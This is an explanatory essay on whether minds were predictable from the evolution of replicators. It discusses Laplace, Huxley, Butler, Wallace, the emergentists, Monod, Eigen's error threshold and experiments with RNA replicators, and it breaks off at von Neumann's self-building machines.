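# Were intelligence and consciousness predictable from the growing complexity of self-replicating systems?

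## What it means to say that minds were predictable

Life on Earth began with things that made copies of themselves. Roughly four billion years later, their descendants include animals that solve problems, and at least some of those animals have experiences. Philosophers and biologists have long asked whether anyone could have predicted this. The question now has practical importance too, because people who build advanced AI systems want to predict the next system's abilities before they build it, and the history of life is the longest record of a simple process producing abilities that its early stages lacked.

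The question can't be answered until "predictable" and "minds" are defined. "Predictable" may mean that the laws of physics allowed no other outcome, or that a well-informed observer would have expected minds to arise, and a person can accept either claim while rejecting the other. "Minds" is also ambiguous because it covers both intelligence and consciousness.

### Replicators and complexity

A replicator, such as DNA, is anything that brings about copies of itself, with occasional errors that pass into later copies. Suppose a pond contains a million replicating molecules, and a copying error produces one that leaves 1 per cent more copies per generation than the rest. Its copies inherit both the error and the advantage. Unless bad luck wipes out the new variant while it is rare, its numbers relative to the others grow by 1 per cent each generation. Since 1.01 multiplied by itself about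 1,400 times comes to a million, the variant makes up half the molecules after about 1,400 generations. Then another error occurs in one of the copies, and the process repeats.

This is natural selection. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, give its core requirements as a population of entities with variation, reproduction and heredity. It doesn't require foresight, because a variant spreads according to how well it copies itself under present conditions, regardless of what it may lead to later. Evolution therefore has no goal from which a forecaster could predict the outcome. The forecaster has to work out which copying errors will occur and which of those will lead to more copies under the conditions at the time.

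A system's complexity is, loosely, how many different parts it has and how intricately they depend on one another. Measuring it requires a narrower definition. *Origins of life* (2025), an overview of research on how life began, mentions recent proposals for measuring the complexity of a single molecule. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises a better-known attempt, the list of "major transitions" that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up in 1995. In a major transition, things that could once replicate independently come to replicate only as parts of something larger. The complex cell, for example, most likely arose when a bacterium began living inside another kind of microbe, an archaeon, and the two stopped reproducing separately. The 1995 list ended with human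 language, but language does not fuse humans into a larger individual, and the stricter list that Mills and colleagues prefer leaves out the origin of humans.

If complexity is measured by counting nested levels, a human is no more complex than a sponge, since both are animals made of complex cells. Someone could therefore have correctly predicted that replicators would form more and more levels without predicting that any of them would think.

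### Intelligence and consciousness

Intelligence concerns what a system can do. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth adopts a definition from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A system can meet this definition without language or a large brain. Seth gives the example of an ant that learns to find its way home through a desert.

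Consciousness concerns experience. Seth starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 claim that there is something it is like to be a conscious organism. There is probably something it is like to be a bat, but probably not a stone.

These definitions allow intelligence and consciousness to occur separately. A system might pursue its goals skilfully in many environments without experiencing anything, and a creature might feel pain but be able to do almost nothing about it. Alan Turing separated the two in 1950, when he accepted that consciousness was mysterious but argued that the mystery did not have to be solved before answering whether machines can think. In actual animals, intelligence and consciousness may well be connected. Seth gives the example of regret, which, unlike disappointment, plausibly requires an ability to weigh the consequences of competing plans. But such a connection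 has to be argued for, and Seth thinks people assume it too readily because they know they are conscious, believe they are intelligent and feel they are special.

An observer can test a forecast of intelligence by watching what animals do, but no comparable test can settle a forecast of consciousness, because researchers disagree about which conditions are enough to produce it.

### Determined and predictable

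In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at a single instant, and could do any calculation with that information. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would know the future as well as the past. Applied to the young Earth, his idea implies that a full enough description of the lifeless planet and its surroundings already settled whether octopuses and humans would evolve.

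Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from an intelligence that could make the calculation, and that astronomy offers only "a feeble idea" of one. Even so, his passage can lead readers to confuse the claim that the past fixes the future with the claim that somebody could predict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* separates the two. Determinism is the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix everything that follows. Predictability depends on what some observer can work out. A deterministic world could therefore be unpredictable to everyone in it, and parts of a world with real chance in it could be highly predictable. For example, nobody can tell when a particular radium atom will decay, yet half of any visible lump of the most common isotope will have decayed in about 1,600 years.

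Several things prevent a real observer from predicting as Laplace's intelligence could, including the amount the observer would need to know. Influences can arrive from space at the speed of light, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determining what happens here over the next month requires the state of everything within a light-month. By the same reasoning, determining what happens on Earth over four billion years requires the state of every particle within about four billion light-years. A perfect description of the early Earth alone would have left out, for example, every asteroid heading towards it.

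Another obstacle is computing power. According to the encyclopedia, mathematical work in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries showed that no intelligence, not even an infinite one, could have the computing power to predict the actual future of a world remotely like ours from inside it. Predicting only a small part of the world does not always help, because many systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow until the outcomes bear no resemblance to each other. The encyclopedia gives the example of a frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle on it. Two balls that start in almost the same direction stay close together as they bounce off the straight walls. Each collision with the obstacle widens the gap, and after several collisions their paths are very different. The laws of motion fix both paths completely, but a player who knows the starting angle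 to a tenth of a degree cannot say where the ball will be after enough bounces.

The laws of physics may also allow more than one future. Many physicists believe that quantum mechanics does, although deterministic versions of the theory exist and the encyclopedia treats the matter as unsettled. If chance is real, even someone with perfect knowledge of the early Earth could have worked out only how probable minds were.

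*Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* (2025), a paper on how life could begin spontaneously, raises a more radical objection to Laplace. It argues that physical calculation needs a space of possible states that someone can lay out in advance, and that evolving life keeps enlarging this space, so nobody could deduce the course of evolution even in principle. The paper states this claim and leaves the full case to other works. The claim is hard to accept about particles, because the possible arrangements of atoms do not change when a new organ evolves. It is much more convincing about the vocabulary people use to make forecasts. Nobody describing a world of bacteria would have listed "wing" or "sentence" among the things that might appear, and nobody can assign a probability to an outcome they have not thought of.

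### Two observers and three grades

The ideal calculator and the trend observer are imaginary forecasters at opposite extremes. The ideal calculator is the intelligence Laplace described. It knows every particle and every law, has unlimited computing power, and is outside the world it computes. The trend observer knows only the record so far and extends its patterns. All real forecasters fall between the two, with a few laws, a partial record and limited time to calculate.

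Even the ideal calculator might have to simulate the whole history of life to learn how it went, because some properties of a whole follow from its parts but show up only when the system runs (weak emergence). Some philosophers suspect that the calculator could not predict consciousness at all, because nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of the parts (strong emergence). The trend observer can extend only a trend that has already begun, and no trend points towards nerve cells before any exist.

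Predictions also differ in how much the forecaster commits to. One can predict that something new will come, what it will be, or when it will come, and each is usually harder to predict than the one before. A family waiting for a baby's first word knows that a word will come and can reasonably guess that it will be "mama", but can't name the day.

Astronomers have managed all three. Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single object and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and, according to Laplace, predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun around the beginning of April 1759. It did so in the middle of March. Laplace reasonably counted the forecast as confirmed, but that judgment depends on how large an error one allows, so a forecast of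 when something will happen means little without a stated margin. Halley and Clairaut also had three earlier visits and one well-understood law to work from, whereas an observer of the early Earth would have had no earlier planet to compare it with.

A forecast of what will happen must likewise state how specific its description is. Mills and colleagues argue that something like humans may have been a probable result of Earth's history, but they decline to call *Homo sapiens* in particular inevitable. These positions are consistent because the first describes a broader outcome. The description must also be specific enough that the forecast could have failed. Something new is bound to happen over a billion years, so a forecaster who predicts only novelty deserves no credit.

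### A short timeline of life

Fossils and chemical traces in rock show that something existed by a certain date, but not how much earlier it arose. Molecular clocks can date earlier origins by using the genetic differences between living species to estimate when they last shared an ancestor. The estimate also depends on a rate of genetic change, which dated fossils help to calibrate. The methods often disagree, sometimes by hundreds of millions of years.

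- Life: by 3.5 billion years ago. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, finds abundant signs of life in rocks from that time onwards and tenuous ones in rocks 3.8 to 3.7 billion years old. She also reports the clock estimate of Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, who put the common ancestor of everything now alive at 4.33 to 4.09 billion years ago.
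- Oxygen-producing photosynthesis: most likely 3.2 to 2.8 billion years ago, on Westall's reading of the geological evidence. Oxygen became a lasting part of the air only later, by 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago.
- Complex cells, the kind with a nucleus that make up animals and plants: the oldest fossils are 1.67 to 1.63 billion years old. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, place the last common ancestor of all living complex cells at 1.80 to 1.67 billion years ago, after an assembly that had begun more than a billion years before. A reply, *Eukaryogenesis* (2026), objects that their sequence of steps rests on a single type of analysis.
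- Animals: the oldest undisputed fossils date from 574 million years ago. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, argue for an origin 800 to 700 million years ago, while a rival clock analysis, which *The evolution of reproduction in Ediacaran–Cambrian metazoans* reports, gives 613 to 593 million.
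- *Homo sapiens*: about 300,000 years ago, the age of the fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco.

Whichever dates one prefers, life existed without animals for more than three quarters of its history, and *Homo sapiens* has been present for less than a ten-thousandth of it. What a trend observer would predict therefore depends on when they are observing. A billion years ago, they could have extrapolated from more than two billion years of microbes and from complex cells, but there were no animals. *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* (Sandin, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that those complex cells had already diversified widely by then. People today can see the whole sequence, but they cannot treat it as a fair sample of what happens on planets, because only a planet where observers evolved has anyone to study its history (an observer selection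 effect).

Anyone who asks whether minds were predictable already knows that they appeared. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define hindsight bias as the belief that an event is more predictable after one knows of it than it was before. In their example, a voter in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60 per cent chance of winning the presidency and, after he wins, puts the August chance at 80 per cent or more. A list that runs from microbes to *Homo sapiens* can produce the same bias, because each entry looks like preparation for the next. The safeguard is to establish what evidence a forecaster had, and only then judge the forecast. The question about minds must therefore specify the observer, what the observer knew, the outcome to be predicted and the grade of predictability.

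## Huxley, Butler and Alexander on what an observer of the early Earth could have foreseen

Thomas Henry Huxley, the English biologist who defended Darwin in public, gave an early answer in *The Genealogy of Animals* (1869), his review of a book by the German biologist Ernst Haeckel. If the whole world, living and not living, results from the molecules of a primitive cloud of gas acting on one another according to definite laws, he wrote, then the present world already "lay, potentially, in the cosmic vapour". A "sufficient intelligence" that knew the properties of those molecules could have predicted the animals of Britain in 1869 as confidently as anyone can say what will happen to breath on a cold winter's day.

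Huxley had in effect set Laplace's ideal calculator a hard problem in biology, since the forecast has to specify the outcome, the place and the year. His comparison with breath makes the problem sound easier than it is. Everyone knows that breath will turn to mist in the cold, but nobody knows where each droplet will go, and predicting a list of British species is more like predicting where each droplet will go. The ideal calculator could make either prediction, but a real observer who can predict the mist may be unable to predict the paths of the droplets.

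Huxley was writing mainly about purpose. Haeckel had set mechanical explanations of life against explanations by design, and Huxley thought both could be true. He imagined two death-watch beetles, wood-boring insects that make a ticking sound, living in the case of a kitchen clock. One studies the works, finds only mechanism and concludes that the clock has no purpose. The other hears the ticking and concludes that the clock is a monstrous beetle whose purpose is to tick. Both are wrong about the clock's purpose, even though a clever clockmaker could predict everything it will do. Similarly, minds could have been predictable from the start without anyone having intended them. Anyone who studies the history of life may be tempted to make the second beetle's mistake, because creatures that think are inclined to treat thinking as the purpose of that history.

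### Butler's ignorant observer

Three years later, in *The Book of the Machines*, the English writer Samuel Butler (1872) imagined a human observer of the early Earth. These three chapters belong to his satirical novel *Erewhon*, about a hidden country whose people have destroyed their advanced machines, and they quote the treatise that persuaded them to do it. The treatise begins with the Earth as a hot ball with a gradually cooling crust. It suggests that if someone "entirely ignorant of all physical science" had seen the Earth then, as if it were some other world that did not concern him, he would have declared it impossible for conscious creatures to develop from such a cinder.

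Huxley and Butler can both be right, because one describes what a person with complete knowledge could have worked out and the other what a person with none would have believed. Someone who had never seen an egg hatch might deny that a bird could come out of all that yolk, while a poultry farmer looks at the same egg and expects a chick in three weeks. Butler's man is worse off even than the trend observer, since he gets a single look at the planet and has no record to extend. He also does something worse than fail to predict consciousness. Knowing nothing about what hot rock can turn into, he was entitled to say that he had no idea. He says "impossible" instead, and Butler builds his argument on that error. In steps, with the fourth left unstated by Butler, it runs:

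1. The Earth once held no life and, to all appearance, no potential for consciousness.
2. An observer who knew no science would then have judged consciousness impossible there.
3. Consciousness came anyway.
4. So an observer who sees no sign of a thing, and cannot imagine how it would arise, has poor grounds for calling it impossible.
5. People today see no sign of consciousness arising in new kinds of thing.
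6. So they have poor grounds for calling that impossible.

Butler then goes from new homes for consciousness to new kinds of mind:

7. Consciousness was itself once new, and it came after living things that acted as individuals and reproduced.
8. Earlier stages also looked final in their time. Fire was once "the end of all things", and later rocks and water were.
9. So a further phase of mind may arise, as different from every known one as an animal's mind is from a plant's.
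10. Human experience gives no help in imagining such a phase, so it would be absurd to try to define it beforehand.

Both conclusions are modest, since steps 6 and 9 concern only what may happen. The comparison between people today and the man watching the cinder is the weak point. People already knew a good deal of science in 1872, and a judgment that something is impossible deserves more trust when the observer knows more about how it works. An engineer who rules out a bridge design, for example, relies on knowledge of how bridges work. The comparison holds up better for consciousness, because researchers still disagree about which conditions produce it.

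Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, objects instead that Butler's argument denies the uniformity of nature, the assumption that the processes at work now have always been at work. But Atmore has Butler claim that nobody could have predicted the nature of consciousness at that time, which is stronger than what Butler wrote. Butler's argument needs only an observer who doesn't know the laws. The laws themselves can stay the same throughout, as they would for Huxley's calculator.

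### From the cinder to the steam engine

The writer of Butler's treatise asks whether anything now on Earth could be an early form of the next phase, and he points to the more advanced machines. He argues that they could become more conscious even though they have little consciousness now, because "a mollusc has not much consciousness" either. He supports this by considering behaviour that looks purely mechanical, such as a potato in a dark cellar sending its shoots towards the window. If such behaviour already involves some consciousness, machines may contain the germs of it too. If it involves none, humans descend from things that had no consciousness at all, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way.

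The writer admits that machines, unlike living things, don't seem to reproduce, but argues that they do. Atmore reports his claim that each part of a steam engine has "its own special breeders", the makers of that part. This stretches the idea of a replicator, because an engine does not bring about copies of itself, although engineers do copy successful designs, with changes. Even if machines did count as replicators, the dilemma would only remove one reason for thinking conscious machines impossible. It gives no reason to expect them, because many things with unconscious ancestors, such as oaks and mushrooms, have presumably stayed unconscious.

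The writer expects conscious machines because machines have developed so quickly. Suppose conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, he says, and look at what machines have done in the last thousand. Like a trend observer, he is extending a trend, here in what machines can do. He offered some possibilities that can now be checked. He thought that the largest machines would probably shrink. He wondered whether machines would one day hear without the help of a human driver's ears, and whether their language would develop into "a speech as intricate as our own". Computers have shrunk enormously, and machines now listen and talk. He also suggested that watches might drive clocks to extinction, which hasn't happened. He gave no dates for any of these suggestions. Still, they seem inconsistent with step 10. Butler thought a new kind of mind indescribable, yet he described new abilities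 long before they arrived, because he could use the words for human ones.

By contrast, according to Big Think's *The philosophers who predicted “ultimate” forms of consciousness*, the novelist George Eliot imagined in 1879 that self-reproducing machines might supersede humans because they lacked consciousness, which she pictured as cargo that slows its owners down. The story of the cooling Earth gives no reason to prefer Butler's forecast to hers.

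It is uncertain how much of this Butler believed, though whether the argument works doesn't depend on his sincerity. Atmore calls *Erewhon* an exercise in irony and finds it debatable how seriously Butler expected readers to take it. In the novel, an unnamed philosopher makes the argument, and the narrator who translates it admits to losing track of it. Some parts of the argument contradict one another, and the novel also quotes an opponent who sees machines as extra limbs and a human being as a "machinate mammal". But Butler had already written a series of newspaper articles on the theme in New Zealand in the early 1860s, so it was more than a passing joke. It seems fair to credit him with inventing the argument without assuming that he feared steam engines or wanted them destroyed.

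### Wallace and the oversized brain

Butler's observer knew no science, but even someone who knows the right theory can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued in print from 1869 that it could not have produced the human mind. He made the case at length in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870).

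Wallace began with the correct point that natural selection cannot prepare an organ for future use. He then put the average brain size of people in what he called savage societies at 26 and that of "civilized" people at 32, on a scale where a large ape's is 10. Yet he thought that people in the first kind of society led lives that demanded hardly more thought than those of wolves or foxes, so natural selection could have given them only "a brain a little superior to that of an ape". Their brains were in fact nearly as large as a philosopher's and, he believed, capable of far more than they ever used them for. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as breeders had produced the London dray-horse.

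Wallace's claim that such lives demand little thought is false and reflects the racial prejudice of his time. Hunter-gatherers need language, planning and a detailed knowledge of animals, plants and one another. A brain that grew because it helped with such work could later do geometry without anyone having prepared it for that, just as fingers that evolved for gripping can play the piano. At least one contemporary review dismissed Wallace's claim about the oversized brain, according to the summary in *Review of Contributions to the Theory of Natural Selection*, an entry in SciPer's index of Victorian periodicals.

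Wallace knew that humans had appeared, so he was working out what he would have expected from natural selection rather than strictly forecasting. He would have expected a slightly cleverer ape. His failure is more telling because he had helped to discover natural selection, and even hindsight bias did not make humans look predictable to him. A forecaster can infer from the theory that useful variations will tend to spread, but must also judge how useful extra intelligence would be to a particular ape, which Wallace got wrong.

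He had a separate argument about consciousness, which does not depend on brain size. He quoted the physicist John Tyndall, who had said in 1868 that even if we could see and follow every molecule in the brain, we would be as far as ever from explaining why their motions go together with feelings. If Tyndall was right, Huxley's claim may not hold for consciousness. An intelligence that predicted every animal in Britain and every movement in their brains might still not know that any of them felt anything.

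### Emergents and the quality above mind

Two British thinkers who drew on each other's work used this gap to develop a general account of novelty. In the early 1920s the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out its main distinction in a lecture, *Emergence*, with an example from chemistry. Carbon and sulphur combine to form carbon bisulphide, now called carbon disulphide. Twelve grams of carbon and 64 grams of sulphur make 76 grams of the compound, and a chemist who knew the proportions could have predicted that weight before any of the compound existed. The weight is a "resultant" because it is the sum of the weights of the parts. But carbon is usually a black solid and sulphur a yellow one, while the compound is a colourless liquid that catches fire easily. Lloyd Morgan called such new properties "emergents". He argued that nobody could predict them before seeing a case, though anyone who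 had seen one could predict the next.

He applied the same idea to matter, life and mind. Someone whose experience stopped at the level of life could not predict the properties of mind, because they depend on a kind of relation among living processes that would not yet exist. Lloyd Morgan put this forward as a hypothesis. It holds for life, for instance, only if life is more than a sum of physical and chemical events, however complex the sum.

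The chemical example no longer holds. Within a few years physicists had developed quantum mechanics, and chemists can now calculate many properties of a molecule from its atoms, even if nobody has made the molecule. Carbon disulphide turned out to be a case of weak emergence, since its properties had seemed impossible to deduce only because the theory of the day was incomplete. Consciousness may turn out differently, but the example shows that failing to deduce a property so far is weak evidence that it can't be deduced.

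Samuel Alexander, a philosopher at Manchester, had already applied the idea to the ideal calculator. In *The Order of Qualities*, Alexander (1920) grants that such a calculator could work out the position of everything at any later time, but says it could not predict what new qualities those arrangements would have "unless he lived to observe them". On this view, the intelligence Huxley imagined could have predicted every movement in Britain in 1869 without learning that anything there was alive or conscious.

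This is hard to accept about life. Alexander himself says that living processes can be expressed "without residue" in physical and chemical terms. A calculator who had charted every movement in and around a bacterium would have watched it feed, repair itself and divide, and it is unclear what would be left to discover. The argument is stronger for consciousness, since a complete chart of movements contains no feelings. The philosopher C. D. Broad soon stated that version most sharply.

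Alexander also thought that the world had risen through a series of levels, from space-time to matter, life and mind. In *Deity and God*, another chapter of the same work, he adds that a further level is coming. He uses "deity" for the quality of the next level up, so for creatures with life but no mind, deity was mind. For humans, it is whatever comes after mind, and it must differ from mind in kind. He wrote that we "cannot know" what that quality is, but that we are "speculatively assured" that the universe is "pregnant" with it.

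Butler had said only that a new phase may come. Alexander is more confident, partly because of the series of levels so far and partly because he takes time to be infinite and always productive. He also relies on what he calls a nisus, a striving in space-time that he thinks has carried things up to mind and will carry them further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Alexander* reports that commentators disagree about what the nisus is, and that he offered his system as a description of the world that fits the facts, without arguing for it. But the next level is not yet a fact that a description could fit. The nisus gives a reason to expect that level only if it is a real tendency and not just a name for the past rise, and a real tendency needs evidence of its own. The encyclopedia adds that on his view deity may never arrive, which is hard to reconcile with his being assured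 of it.

Alexander's forecast of deity has so little content that it is also impossible to check. He placed deity in the future, but Lloyd Morgan, sketching the same scheme, wrote that it had already emerged in some people. Neither named an observation that would show who was right.

### Monod's roulette wheel

Half a century after Alexander, the French biologist Jacques Monod used the same metaphor to deny that life or humanity had been on the way. In a book first published in French in 1970, he wrote, "The universe was not pregnant with life nor the biosphere with man" (English version as reproduced by Quotewise, a collection of quotations).

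Monod (1972) argues in the English edition of *Chance and Necessity* that everything new in living things begins with an accidental change in DNA, and that the cause of the change is unconnected to its effect on the organism. He compares this to an accident in which Dr Brown is hurrying to a patient when Jones, a carpenter repairing a nearby roof, drops his hammer and kills him. Each man's movements may have had ordinary causes, but the two chains of causes were independent, and nobody who followed only one of them could have foreseen the accident. Monod adds that mutations are also quantum events, so the physics itself makes them uncertain.

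Monod allowed an exception for Laplace's world, where the past fixes everything and Brown "was always fated to die" under the hammer. An ideal calculator following both men would see the accident coming. Monod's case against Huxley therefore depends on chance in physics. But such coincidences are enough to make individual mutations unpredictable to a real observer.

Evolution's outcome could still be predictable even if individual mutations are not. A casino cannot predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it can forecast its yearly profit fairly well because the odds favour the house on every spin. Selection could have a similar effect. If many different mutations would each improve an animal's eyesight, better eyesight may be likely even though no particular mutation is. Monod's account of mutation does not settle how often evolution works like this.

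Monod's denial about humans also has a condition, which the famous line omits. In the fuller passage on Quotewise, he says that if the emergence of humans was unique, as that of life may have been, then its chances beforehand were "infinitely slender". This doesn't follow, because something that has happened once, on the one planet anyone has studied, may have been likely or unlikely. Monod goes on to say that "our number came up in the Monte Carlo game", but every spin of the wheel produces some number. *Homo sapiens* in particular could have been very unlikely even if some thinking animal was likely.

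### Can past novelties predict the next one?

Monod's doubts about the past do not settle whether anyone can use it to predict the future. Butler's second argument and Alexander's forecast both rely on the induction that because new levels have kept appearing, another may, or will, appear. Alexander has only three main examples, matter, life and mind, each of which he thought arose from something simpler. Laplace's rule for such runs is that if something has happened in all of *n* similar trials, and every possible value of its chance was equally credible beforehand, the probability that it will happen in the next trial is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For three cases, the probability is four fifths.

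However, the same history can give a probability near one or near zero, depending on what counts as a trial. Alexander wondered whether chemical behaviour deserved a separate level in his list and whether electricity came before matter. Lloyd Morgan counted every new kind of atom and molecule as an emergence and thought there were too many to number. On his count, another novelty is practically certain, but a new molecule would be enough to fulfil the forecast. Someone could also count lineages of living things and ask how many developed minds. On that count, the step to mind has hardly ever happened, because most life on Earth consists of bacteria and archaea, which according to Big Think are almost certainly not conscious.

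Alexander also chose his cases in hindsight. He picked the steps that led to minds like his own, and the steps that led to any result look like an unbroken ascent when traced back from it. An observer selection effect makes this worse, because anyone able to list the levels will find that every level below their own was followed by another, whether or not anything will follow theirs.

Some nineteenth-century writers looked for the trend in other animals. According to Big Think, the American geologist James Dwight Dana noticed that several lines of crustaceans had separately developed the crab's form, with a large head region and a reduced abdomen. In 1852 he called the concentration of the nervous system "cephalization", and he came to see it as a general law of evolution. In 1885 the German philosopher Carl du Prel argued that because the senses had multiplied from the oyster to the human,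 evolution could be expected to add more. Dana at least had several separate cases, but he extended a pattern in some animals to all living matter, and biologists now reject the idea that evolution has a built-in direction.

The induction also gives no indication of when the next level will appear. Animals took far longer to follow the first life than life took to follow the Earth's formation, and two such unequal gaps give no basis for expecting the next level in a million years rather than in five billion. No delay, however long, would therefore show that Alexander was wrong.

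Butler's weaker conclusion still holds. Seeing no sign of something and being unable to imagine how it would arise are poor grounds for calling it impossible. Wallace's case suggests that experts, too, should be slow to rule out what their theory seems not to allow. But this supports only the lowest grade of prediction, and only as a possibility. To estimate the probability of the next novelty, a forecaster needs a process that can run many times, so that someone can count how often new abilities appear.

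## Self-copying molecules and programs: does complexity grow by itself?

Chemists can run replicators repeatedly in test tubes, and programmers can do the same on computers, which gives forecasters the repeated trials that the Earth's history can't. In the best-known early experiment, the replicators became simpler. Such experiments test an assumption behind many forecasts of minds, that replicators become more complex if they keep copying themselves for long enough.

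### A virus that shrank

RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, is a chain of four kinds of units called bases, and some viruses use it for their genes. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the RNA of one such virus, Qβ, into a tube with a supply of bases and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a little of the product into a fresh tube, let it copy again, and continued for 74 transfers. They gradually cut the time between transfers to five minutes, which favoured the molecules that finished copying first.

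Inside bacteria, the virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme. In the tube it needed neither, because the experimenters supplied the enzyme and the RNA didn't have to infect anything. A molecule that lost those genes by accident was shorter and took less time to copy. After the fourth transfer, the new RNA could no longer infect bacteria. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length and was producing new copies 15 times as fast as the original. Its shorter length made copying about six times as fast, and the rest of the gain came from the enzyme adding bases 2.6 times as fast.

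The team wrote that this outcome "might have been expected on a priori grounds", and they were right. Anyone who understood natural selection and knew the conditions in the tube could have predicted that the RNA would become shorter and faster to copy, though not which bases it would lose. But the predictable change was a loss of complexity. Extra parts spread only if they help replication more than they hinder it. Animals can also become simpler. Tapeworms have no gut, although they descend from worms that had one.

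The experiment shows that copying, variation and selection are not enough to make replicators grow. Replicators may not shrink in general, though, because the tube was an unusually easy environment.

### How errors limit length

Copying errors can keep replicators short even where a longer one would be more useful. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a sequence can be before errors destroy it. Suppose that a sequence has *L* bases and that the chance of miscopying each one is *u*. The chance of a perfect copy is then (1 − *u*) multiplied by itself *L* times, which is close to e^(−*uL*) when *u* is small. Suppose also that the sequence makes *s* copies in the time its mutants take to make one. It can hold its own only if its perfect copies outnumber theirs, so *s* × e^(−*uL*) must be greater than 1. Rearranging this gives the maximum length:

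*L* = ln(*s*)/*u*

The term ln is the natural logarithm. If *s* is 10 and *u* is 0.01, the maximum length is 2.3 divided by 0.01, or about 230 bases. At that length only one copy in ten is perfect, which cancels out the tenfold advantage. In anything longer, errors build up faster than selection can remove them. Accuracy affects the maximum much more than advantage does. Raising *s* from 10 to 100 only doubles it, to 460 bases, while making errors ten times rarer raises it to 2,300.

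The limit creates a problem for the origin of life that *Hypercycle* calls Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying requires a good enzyme, which requires a long gene, but a long gene can't survive until copying is accurate.

Later work has eased the paradox without removing it. Eigen's simple formula assumes that every mutation is harmful, but many are not. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* gives a version that allows for harmless mutations. If half of all mutations are harmless, the maximum length in the example rises from 230 bases to about 460. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, applied a formula of this kind to 305 short RNAs that either speed up a chemical reaction or bind to a particular molecule. They found that copying with 99 per cent accuracy would be enough to preserve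 all of them. But they point out that preserving single genes is easier than preserving a whole genome.

Chemists have come close to finding a molecule on which the formula can be tested directly. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes an RNA only 45 bases long that can copy RNA without any protein. The chemists obtained it by searching trillions of random RNAs and then running further rounds of selection. An RNA is copied in two steps. It first serves as a template for a complementary strand, which then serves as a template for the original sequence. The small RNA carried out both steps, but in separate reactions, with a yield of about 0.2 per cent after 72 days, and for the second step the chemists had to add a ready-made piece six bases long.

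The 45-base RNA copied its own sequence into the complementary strand with 94.1 per cent accuracy per base. At that accuracy, Eigen's formula gives a maximum length of about 39 bases for a molecule with a tenfold advantage, slightly too short for this RNA. Gianni and colleagues got a similar result from a more detailed model, built from the measured performance of thousands of mutants. In that model, less than 0.5 per cent of the population would stay active at 94.1 per cent accuracy, compared with about 12 per cent at 97.4 per cent, which a larger RNA has achieved.

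A forecaster on the early Earth who knew the error rate could therefore have ruled out long genomes until copying improved. But they could not have predicted from the error rate alone that genomes would then grow, because better copying permits longer sequences without making them advantageous.

### Parasites and partners

*Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) describes a later experiment with the Qβ enzyme in which complexity did increase. The researchers used an RNA that carried the gene for the enzyme that copied it. They placed it in tiny droplets of water in oil, together with purified machinery from the bacterium *E. coli* that turns genes into proteins. Every five hours they mixed some of the old droplets with fresh ones and stirred them hard enough to make droplets merge and split. They did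 this for 240 rounds.

Some RNAs lost the enzyme gene, as the virus had in 1967, and survived as parasites that used their neighbours' enzymes. Parasites are shorter, so they copy faster and can take over, after which nothing makes the enzyme. In *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, Higgs (2026) explains that theory predicts this takeover if all the molecules mix freely. Droplets prevent it because a droplet full of parasites produces few copies of anything, while droplets with plenty of hosts do well. Slow movement on a surface has a similar effect because it keeps copiers near other copiers.

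Mizuuchi and colleagues started with one lineage and ended with five. Three were hosts with their own enzyme gene, and two were parasites. One host made an enzyme that copied all five lineages, and one of the parasites depended on that host alone. In simulations based on the measured copying rates, removing one lineage tended to drive another to extinction, even when the removed lineage was a parasite. So the population had more kinds of parts, and they depended on one another in more intricate ways. The individual molecules had not grown, since the common mutations were single-base changes and deletions.

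The team also restarted the experiment twice with material from about a third of the way through. Several hosts and parasites again came to coexist, but with different mutations. Someone who had seen one run could have predicted that a network would form in the next, but not its sequences. This is weaker evidence than three separate runs would be, because all three shared the first third.

Parasites may even have helped the network to grow. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* reports simulations in which a host and a parasite could persist under a wider range of conditions than two hosts could, and two hosts with one parasite did better than three hosts. This would be hard to predict from the general idea that selection favours fast copying, because it depends on which molecules copy which others.

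Still, five lineages after 1,200 hours is a modest gain. The most complicated components in the droplets, those that make proteins, came from bacteria that had evolved over billions of years.

### Von Neumann's builder

A car factory is far more complicated than the cars it makes. In the late 1940s the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can build others as complex as themselves or more so, while those below it can build only simpler things.

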